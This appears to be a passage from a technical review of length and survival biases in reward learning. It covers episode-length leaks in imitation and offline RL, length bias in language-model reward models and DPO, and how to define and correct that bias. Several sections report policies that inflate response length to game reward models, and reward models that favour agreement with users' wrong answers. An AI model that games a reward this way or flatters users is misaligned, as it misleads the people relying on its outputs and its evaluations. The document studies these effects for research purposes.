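The maintainers of the imitation library reply that the absorbing-state correction doesn't remove the information leak, but only lets every algorithm exploit it equally well. Hopper supports their view. A beginner that falls enters the absorbing state, while an expert that stays up until the time limit never does. The discriminator can therefore recognise a fall from the single coordinate that marks the absorbing state, without using any information about how the robot hops. The agent now learns not to end the episode from the demonstrations rather than from the reward formula, which is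 an improvement, but much of the training signal still comes from the termination rule.

The library therefore stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its algorithm for learning from human preferences on a variable-horizon task. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or the related method DAgger, because both learn from individual steps and can't exploit episode length. A companion project, seals, supplies fixed-horizon versions of common robot tasks.

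Users can switch off the check, and the maintainers describe three situations in which this may be appropriate:

- Someone wants to study the bias itself, for instance by comparing fixed and variable horizons.
- A programmer only needs to test that the code still runs on variable-horizon tasks.
- The termination rule is trivial compared with the task, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over. The maintainers still want researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

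The maintainers have the stronger case when the goal is to compare algorithms. They point out that the leak can create illusory differences between algorithms, or even between two implementations of the same algorithm, if their built-in biases differ. Someone who just wants a working robot has less reason to give up a useful signal. A fall detector is cheap, and training on its output is fine as long as nobody attributes its contribution to the demonstrations. That robot still needs the absorbing-state correction or a suitable offset, because its task really does end, and removing the leak from a benchmark doesn't change that.

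### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Episode length can also leak information into training in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent never acts during training and instead learns from a fixed set of recordings with a reward label on each step. Li and colleagues replaced these labels with wrong ones: zero for every step, a random number from 0 to 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms on a range of robot tasks.

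These results are for one of the algorithms, ATAC, and a score of 100 is roughly an expert's. "Medium" recordings come from a moderately good policy, "medium-replay" recordings come from many policies, and "medium-expert" recordings include an expert's.

| Recordings | Score in the data | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
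| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, the reversed Hopper reward penalizes the robot for being upright and for moving forward, yet the agent scored twice as high as the recordings it learned from. It stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

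The explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means that they assign low value to actions that might lead outside the recorded data. If $\mu(s,a)$ is how often action $a$ in state $s$ occurs in the data, let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 where $\mu(s,a) = 0$ and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu} \le 0,$$

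where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the labels and $V^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum under policy $\pi$. In other words, the agent maximises the labelled reward among policies that stay within the data. They call this tendency a survival instinct, although it is a tendency to stay in familiar states and not necessarily to prolong the episode.

The second part is what the data contain. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, and for the runs with wrong rewards the researchers also removed the last step of each fall. A policy that falls therefore leaves the data, and one that stays in the data for a long time has to stay upright. Li and colleagues say that data have a length bias if longer recordings come closer to the best possible return. This is a property of the recordings, unlike the length bias of a reward model. Their formal condition is that, for some small $\epsilon$,

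$$V^\pi_{c_\mu} \le \delta \quad \Longrightarrow \quad V^*_r - V^\pi_r \le \frac{\epsilon + O(\delta)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V^*_r$ the best achievable return. A policy that hardly ever leaves the data must then be nearly optimal. If the condition holds, any labels between −1 and 1 can produce good behaviour.

HalfCheetah is a useful control because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. On its medium-expert data, wrong rewards lowered the score from 91.5 to between 41 and 46, well below behavioural cloning. The reward also mattered more on Hopper's medium-replay data. Those data come from a mixture of policies, so there are many ways to stay within them, some of which perform poorly.

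The researchers chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of label, using the agent's true score on the task. They tried at most four settings, but this still gave agents trained on wrong rewards some help from the true reward. Removing the falls also affected scores by itself, so the true-reward column for Hopper and Walker2d uses the same trimmed recordings. With the true reward, another algorithm, CQL, scored 81.4 on Walker2d's medium data but only 2.1 once the falls were removed. Its score of 2.0 with zero reward is therefore not good evidence that the labels caused it to fail.

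In tasks with a goal, the survival instinct can lead an agent to reach it. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm tasks, in which they added a marker that made success an endpoint and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. A pessimistic algorithm treats the successful endpoint as a state the agent can stay in for ever, and the cut-off attempts as leading to something unknown. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and 92 per cent with the reversed one. Without the success marker, every recording would have lasted 500 steps and the data would generally not have had this bias.

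Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates an offline algorithm also train it on wrong rewards. From the worst of these runs, they estimate how much the data alone contribute:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\}}.$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is the estimated best possible return, and each $J$ is the true return of an agent trained on that kind of wrong reward. With 100 as the best possible score, the estimate is about 12 for Hopper's medium recordings and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert ones. A learned reward that leads to a score of 90 on the Hopper recordings has done no better than an all-zero reward, whereas the same score on the HalfCheetah recordings would be about twice the score from an all-zero reward.

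## Length bias in reward models for language models

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher than their quality warrants. A chatbot's reward model scores only the finished response and does not add up rewards over steps, so length affects the score as a property of the text, as tone or layout might.

To compare this with a survival bonus, write the score as

$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x,|y|),$$

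where $q$ is the score that the response's quality warrants, $|y|$ is its length in tokens and $g$ is whatever length adds on its own. The reward model has a length bias on prompt $x$ if $g$ rises with $|y|$. In the simplest case $g = \alpha|y|$, and the incentive to keep writing is then the same as from a survival bonus of $\alpha$ per token. With $\alpha = 0.005$, 200 extra tokens add 1 to the score, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer of two equally good responses a 73 per cent chance of winning.

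But $g$ doesn't have to be a straight line. It could level off after a few hundred tokens, rise for essay questions and fall for yes-or-no questions, or fall everywhere. Its origin also differs from that of a survival bonus, which equal-length comparisons can't determine. Comparisons of whole responses contain information about $g$ because the two responses usually differ in length.

Researchers cannot observe $q$ directly, so they use proxies. The easiest is the correlation between score and length, which ignores quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people often favour more detailed answers, so the right correlation may not be zero. Other studies change a response's length while keeping its content roughly fixed, or compare the reward model's choices with people's. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*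 (2026) measures length in characters, while others use words or tokens.

### Splitting the gain between longer and better responses

In an early study, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used it to score 4,000 responses from a language model, and the scores rose with length. This correlation can't show whether the longer responses were also better, or what happens when a language model trains on the scores.

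Singhal and colleagues studied the training itself, using three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange and uses upvotes to measure preference. RLCD contains conversations in which a program produced the better and worse replies by giving a model different prompts. For each collection, they fitted a reward model and then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against it with PPO.

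Scores and lengths both went up with training. To separate the two, the researchers sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and calculated the change in average score within each bin. The average of these changes, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, estimates how much the score would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
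|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total rise in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from writing longer responses, and only 2 per cent was not due to length. That figure is shaky because few responses from before training were as long as those from after it, which left little data for comparing responses of similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with three times the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15 per cent for WebGPT, 57 per cent for Stack and 19 per cent for RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and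 RLCD.

Stack looks better, but its starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so training had little room to make responses longer. The higher share may reflect that limit more than the quality of the reward model.

### A reward for length alone

If most of the gain comes from length, a reward that measures only length should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tried this with

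$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a further check, they took eight responses from the untrained starting model and kept the longest. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, then compared each system's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each system won, with its average length in tokens.

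| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward matched the learned one to within two percentage points in every case. It is the same kind of baseline as live-long in the Atari games, and the learned rewards did worse against it than D-REX did against live-long in most games.

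The simulated annotators may simply prefer longer text. That could explain the whole result on Stack, where picking the longest of eight responses sampled before training did as well as length-only training. It can't fully explain the results on WebGPT and RLCD. There, the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those from length-only training but won only about half the time, so the training must have changed something besides length.

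The researchers suspect that the drift penalty discourages the model from padding its responses with repetition. Repeating a sentence is an easy way to reach a target length, but the starting model would rarely do so, so the penalty falls more heavily on repetition than on added description. Removing the penalty cut the win rate on RLCD from 64 to 51 per cent, which fits this idea. So the length-only reward probably does improve responses somewhat, though their quality comes from the starting model's habits. The experiment shows that a win rate of 58 per cent from simulated annotators is poor evidence of a good reward model, but it doesn't show what human readers would have thought of the responses, because no people judged them.

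Singhal and colleagues also tried to find which part of the process made responses longer. They tested a stronger drift penalty, a penalty on length, rescaled scores and a rule that dropped long responses during training. Several of these runs failed to raise the reward. In the others, responses were usually shorter than under standard training but always longer than before training, and length still accounted for a similar share of the gain in reward.

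The reward models seemed to be a source of the length bias. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The models' small size didn't seem to be the main problem, since reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate.

### How a weak cue becomes a strong preference

The comparison data lean slightly towards longer responses. The longer response was preferred in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT's pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack's and 63.1 per cent of RLCD's. Even a lean as small as WebGPT's can lead to a correlation of 0.72.

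The two numbers measure different things. Suppose a reward model could learn nothing about WebGPT's answers except that the longer one wins 55.7 per cent of the time. The best fit would score the longer answer higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23.$$

A reward model could have only a weak preference for longer responses and still produce scores that depend on nothing except length. The WebGPT reward model was fairly close to this. It picked the preferred response 61.5 per cent of the time, about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer one. A language model trained with such a reward model will write longer responses even if each extra sentence adds only a small reward, because little else reliably raises the score.

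To investigate why reward models learn to favor length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the model scored the preferred response above the other in each pair over five passes through the data. Most of these margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Where the margin was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, both when it ranked the pair correctly and when it ranked it incorrectly.

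The researchers conclude that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred response, may dominate training. This is plausible, but any reward model that relies on length would produce the same pattern, so the plot is better evidence that the model relies on length than of why it does.

When the data were balanced so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length, the correlation between reward and length disappeared on WebGPT, but accuracy dropped to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. That reward model seems to have learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so other features of the preferred responses must go along with length.

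Optimisation then leads the language model to write longer responses than those used to fit the reward model. Responses in the WebGPT comparisons averaged 169 tokens, compared with 230 after training. For RLCD the averages were 45 and 94, although the starting model already averaged 59. The true increases may be larger, because the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens when measuring them. At these lengths, the reward model's training data contains few examples of responses that were too long, and nothing in the fit forces $g$ to stop rising.

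The bias can also favour shorter responses. Singhal and colleagues also fitted a reward model to Anthropic's comparisons for harmlessness alone, and found a correlation with length of about −0.3. Training against this reward model did not make responses longer. They point out that a short response, such as a refusal to answer, is often harmless.

### Leading reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their comparison data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five openly available reward models to see which biases remain. Three belong to the second version of the Skywork family, including the model then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and a 2023 model based on the DeBERTa network.

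Their main test of length bias varies length while holding correctness fixed. For each of a set of GSM8K school mathematics problems, they had a language model write a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then asked it to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, and the rewrites averaged 477 words. If length doesn't matter, a reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer rewrite.

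They also measured correlations between score and length across all responses in RewardBench 2, among 64 responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval (a set of general instructions), and among 64 solutions to the same GSM8K problem.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Correlation, all of RewardBench 2 | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | Correlation within GSM8K problems |
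|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it scored the correct one higher 84 per cent of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models show the opposite bias. Padding a correct solution made them more likely to score an incorrect one higher, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for verbose answers.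 Some of the drop could also come from mistakes or confusing passages introduced in the rewriting, which a good reward model should mark down.

Across RewardBench 2, reward is clearly positively correlated with response length for all five models, even AllenAI's, which had the largest penalty for padding. Among responses to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations are small, and some are negative.

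The correlation between score and length across RewardBench 2 mixes different prompts. All scores for a prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary amount, $b(x)$. If $b(x)$ happens to be high for prompts that call for long answers, scores and lengths will be correlated even if the reward model has no preference between long and short answers to the same prompt. The benchmark's labels also depend on length. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding superficial cues in text data, found that length changed the odds of a response being the preferred one by a factor of two in one RewardBench 2 subset. In another, length and formatting were among the strongest clues to which response was rejected. A perfectly accurate reward model could therefore show a correlation with length on these subsets.

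The shape of $g$ may explain why the padding test and the within-problem correlations give different results. The 64 solutions to a problem vary in length as ordinary solutions do, whereas the rewrites were deliberately made nearly three times as long. A reward model's scores could be unaffected by ordinary variation in length and still fall with heavy padding, so whether such a model has a length bias depends on which responses it scores.

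*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point by defining a reward model's reliance on features such as length by the straight-line fit that best predicts the model's scores from those features. This reliance depends on both the reward model and the set of responses, so it can change when the responses change. Researchers usually measure it on a fixed collection, but training acts on the policy-induced distribution, meaning the responses the language model writes as it learns. A correlation near zero on the fixed collection therefore doesn't guarantee that training won't change response length. The audit has the same limitation, because its 64 responses per prompt came from a small language model that had not trained against any of these reward models.

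Length was only one of the biases that Fein and colleagues found:

- **Hedging:** Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The penalty was larger for the four newer models than for DeBERTa, though DeBERTa had less accuracy to lose.
- **Agreement with the user:** When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, it favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.
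- **Position:** Accuracy depended on where the correct option stood in a list, strongly for DeBERTa and less so for most of the others.
- **Style:** Scores correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models.

### Other recent tests

A year earlier, reward models trained on the previous Skywork data still tended to prefer wordy answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4o make an answer wordier, then rewrite the wordy version as a plain one. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting would not be mistaken for an effect of length. Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges compared the pairs and preferred the wordy version 60.1 per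 cent of the time.

The study also covered lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases overall. On average across the five features, people mildly disliked the features when they stood out (a correlation with preference of −0.12), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36). This gap varied by feature, and people and reward models largely agreed about lists.

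The two studies used tests too different to show that the length bias changed sign between 2025 and 2026, or that better data caused such a change. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two versions of the same answer to an everyday question, whereas Fein and colleagues compared a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Running both tests on both generations of models would show whether the bias changed sign.

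Some reward models in use still reward presentation over what people prefer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred one response although style favoured the other. Before any correction, five reward models ranked the human-preferred response higher between 20 and 51 per cent of the time, averaging 33 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The test covers style in general, not only length, and it includes only these conflicts, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

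The evidence from 2026 does not suggest that reward models generally prefer long responses or that developers have solved length bias. It comes from open models, and the reward models behind commercial chatbots may be more or less biased.

### Length growth without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF since 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It starts from the ideal policy under RLHF, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$. Solving for the reward gives

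$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons, as $b(x)$ does. Training can then adjust $\pi$ itself until the first term, called the implicit reward, predicts people's choices.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a language model's responses much longer than those in its training data, even though the model never writes new responses for a reward model to score during training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's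 responses were about twice as long on average, well outside the range typical of the data. They were longer when the tie to the starting model was weaker.

In the dialogue task, responses nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, although responses kept getting longer. This is consistent with the model learning an easy cue first. However, GPT-4 is known to rate longer responses higher, so this bias may partly explain the early peak.

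Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the comparison data, but that length explained between 30 and 46 per cent of its variance on the trained model's own responses. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, exploits length outside the data it was fitted to.

Part of that contrast follows from the formula. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens,

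$$\lambda \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. When the trained model writes the response, the expected value of each term is $\lambda$ times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Longer responses will therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the model has no preference for length. No such rule applies to responses that someone else wrote. The doubling in length is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers define the reward.

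Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their three collections. Average lengths rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than with PPO, but DPO's implicit reward was also less accurate than the separate reward model, at 57, 62 and 78 per cent against 62, 70 and 80, so the shorter responses don't show that DPO learned people's preferences better. DPO can also add unnecessary length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a modified version produced responses 10 to 40 per cent shorter while outperforming the original.

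## Whether length is a confounder or part of quality

A reward model's score can be split into a part due to quality, $q$, and a part due to length, $g$, but defining these parts doesn't determine how much of the score belongs to each. A longer answer may score higher because its length impresses the reader, or because it explains something the shorter one leaves out. A correction for length that suits the first case would remove deserved credit in the second.

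### Confounders, mediators and spurious features

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Let $C$ be the content of an answer, $L$ its length and $S$ the score that a person or a reward model gives it. Besides any direct effect of content on the score, length could come in through any of these patterns:

$$\text{confounder: } C \leftarrow L \rightarrow S \qquad \text{mediator: } C \rightarrow L \rightarrow S \qquad \text{by-product: } L \leftarrow C \rightarrow S$$

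Length is a confounder if it influences both content and score. For example, a word limit determines how much a writer can cover, and a reader may score the answer partly on its length. In that case, comparing answers of equal length removes the part of the association between content and score that is due to length.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Length is a mediator if adding an explanation makes the answer longer and readers rate longer answers higher. Holding length fixed removes this part of the explanation's effect on the score, which is a good idea only if the designer doesn't want the score to include it.

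If better content raises both length and score, but extra words alone don't affect the score, then length is a by-product of content. Content is then the confounder, because it makes length appear to affect the score. Removing the association between length and score also removes some of the credit for content.

A small example shows how much. Suppose an answer's quality is the number of correct points it makes, $n$, and each point takes 50 words. Answers also contain $p$ words of padding, unrelated to $n$. Let the standard deviation be 2 for $n$ and 100 for $p$. A perfect reward model gives the score $n$, which has a correlation of 0.71 with length. The best straight-line fit attributes 0.01 to each word, and subtracting that leaves

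$$n - 0.01\,(50n + p) = 0.5n - 0.01p.$$

This score has no correlation with length, but each correct point now adds half as much to the score, and 100 words of padding cancel two correct points. The score's correlation with true quality has fallen from 1 to 0.71.

"Spurious feature" is a broader term for something that correlates with quality without contributing to it. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. The classification therefore depends on which features are listed. In the example, length is spurious if the list includes the number of correct points. Otherwise it is relevant, because it helps predict that number. Lamparth and colleagues expect length to be relevant under this definition in most real data, since they think longer answers are better partly because they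 are more comprehensive.

### Where the word fits

If a chatbot repeats its answer in other words and the score rises, length has raised the score without improving the content. This is a bias but not yet confounding. If the chatbot was padding to meet a word target, however, the target both lowered the quality and raised the score. Across many such answers, length is a confounder in the strict sense.

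When an answer is longer because it is fuller and more correct, length is a mediator if readers react to length itself, and a by-product if they react only to the content. It is not a confounder in either case, because the content caused the length.

If a walking robot's true task is to stay upright, greater skill makes its episodes longer, and a longer episode is a success. Duration is therefore a mediator between skill and success, and a reward that didn't depend on it would no longer capture the task. When researchers compare two imitation algorithms on this task, a survival bonus in only one algorithm's reward formula can still confound the comparison, though duration itself does not.

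Calling episode length a "confounder" is usually imprecise when a robot should finish fast. With a survival bonus, the robot would get more reward by delaying even if nobody had misread an association in the data. The term is also imprecise when people prefer longer clips because they show more progress. Clip length then affects the choice through progress, so progress is a mediator.

Papers on language models often use "confounder" for any misleading correlate. Shen and colleagues call length a confounding factor, but say only that it might be correlated with the prompt and response, perhaps through a common cause or annotators' habits. Later in the passage, they call the prompt and response the confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calls length both a "confounder" and a "mediator". In its diagram, the choice of language model affects answer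 length, which affects the judge's preference, so "mediator" is the accurate term.

### Zero correlation or an unchanged score

Some methods aim to make reward and length uncorrelated. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. It then trains the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks because the effect of length on reward changes as the reward model changes.

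Yet the researchers who developed this method doubt that zero is the right target, because people often prefer thorough explanations to brief, vague ones and sometimes ask for more detail.

In the curve Lamparth and colleagues fitted, reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. They consider this consistent with each extra token adding less information as answers grow. But a simple preference for answers that look substantial could level off in the same way, so the curve doesn't settle whether length is a confounder or part of quality.

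Methods based on causal reasoning have a different aim. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward that would stay the same if only the length changed:

$$r\big(T(z)\big) = r\big(T(z')\big) \quad \text{for all lengths } z \text{ and } z',$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been at length $z$. They call this counterfactual invariance.

Invariance to padding conflicts with zero correlation with length whenever useful content makes answers longer. In the example above, padding doesn't change the perfect score $n$, yet its correlation with length is 0.71. The corrected score has no correlation with length, but it falls with every word of padding.

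Wang and colleagues can't train for invariance directly because they lack pairs of responses that differ only in length. They note that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. They instead aim for a weaker condition, statistical independence between length and what the model computes from the response. Their method sorts responses into bins by length and penalises differences in the whole distribution of rewards between bins, which is stricter than requiring zero correlation between length and reward.

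They describe independence as necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Its necessity depends on their causal diagram, in which nothing makes length and useful content increase together. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, which is more permissive because preferred responses can then be both longer and higher-scoring overall. In a footnote, they explain that "true" causality here means whatever the user believes to be true, so the designer has to decide beforehand that length shouldn't count.

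### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Before anyone can argue about the right correlation, they have to say which correlation they mean. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question | 20, 40, 60 | 3, 2, 1 |
| A request for an explanation | 220, 240, 260 | 8, 7, 6 |

For each prompt, the shortest answer scores highest, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Pooling all six answers gives +0.89 because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores.

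Subtracting 5 from the second prompt's scores doesn't change how the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt, but it lowers the pooled correlation from +0.89 to −0.16. The within-prompt correlations stay at −1. Training also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is more relevant.

*Poolwise* (2026) suggests that real differences between prompts in a reward model's average score are a poor guide to quality. It compared the model's average score for each prompt with people's average rating of the answers. The two correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, and at 0.00 to 0.09 on Reddit posts. People's average ratings of one half of the answers correlated with their average ratings of the other half at 0.38 and 0.54 on the two datasets.

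Pooling can therefore also make a correction look better than it is. When Lamparth and colleagues tested one published correction on five reward models, the pooled correlation fell in average size from 0.316 to 0.037, while the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Grouping also matters for other kinds of scores. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), language models judged how sycophantic 1,200 responses from Google's Gemini models were. The correlation between length and sycophancy was 0.178 across all responses, but ranged from −0.163 to 0.548 within categories of prompt. The negative value came from prompts that invited praise of the user, where the most flattering replies were short and effusive. A judge that simply favoured length should have produced a positive correlation in every category, so length alone can't explain the scores. But the researchers couldn't tell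 whether the positive correlations came from judges reacting to length or from long responses containing more flattery. Grouping by prompt has the same limit, since the longer of two answers to one question may also be the better one.

### Pairs of answers that differ only in length

The most direct test would give a reward model two answers that differ only in length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as the average change in reward if a response gained that attribute and nothing else changed:

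$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute, such as being long. Only one version exists, so the researchers ask a language model to write the other.

The rewriter also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. In one test, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the reward model gives lower rewards to reviews that open with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6.

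RATE therefore rewrites every response twice and compares the two rewrites, so that changes common to both cancel. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method to compare wordy answers with plain ones. The proof that RATE gives an unbiased estimate assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute.

RATE correctly estimated that length has almost no effect on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, a test case where the answer was known in advance. On several leading reward models, it estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the simple comparison.

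For length, however, the first assumption is doubtful. Shortening an answer tends to drop details, and lengthening it tends to add details or filler, so the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a rewriter shortens a detailed answer and then lengthens it again, it may replace the lost details with filler. RATE would then mostly measure how the reward model responds to filler. A small effect would suggest that filler has little influence on the reward, but it wouldn't show how much of the reward for ordinary long answers comes from their content.

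Hu, Song and colleagues varied padding and detail separately in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). They had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers against the originals. Answers pasted three times lost more often than they won, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be comprehensive beat the originals, and concise ones lost. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

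This is good evidence that GPT-4 as a judge doesn't reward just any extra text. It's weaker evidence that length has no effect of its own, because a triple copy is an obvious defect, and the penalty for it could outweigh a mild preference for length. The paper's measure of information, conditional entropy, also rose with word count, so the detailed answers were both longer and more informative by that measure.

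### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues adjust for length statistically instead of rewriting answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark has a language model answer 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. The share of comparisons won is easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9 per cent of comparisons against its own standard answers when the researchers asked it to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

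To estimate what the win rate would be at equal lengths, they fit the judge's preferences with

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first two terms, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, represent the general strength of the model and the baseline. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is its standard deviation. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, very large differences in length have little extra effect. The length-controlled win rate is computed with the $\phi$ term set to zero. If $\phi = 1$, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer but otherwise equal would win about 68 per cent of comparisons before the adjustment and 50 per cent after it.

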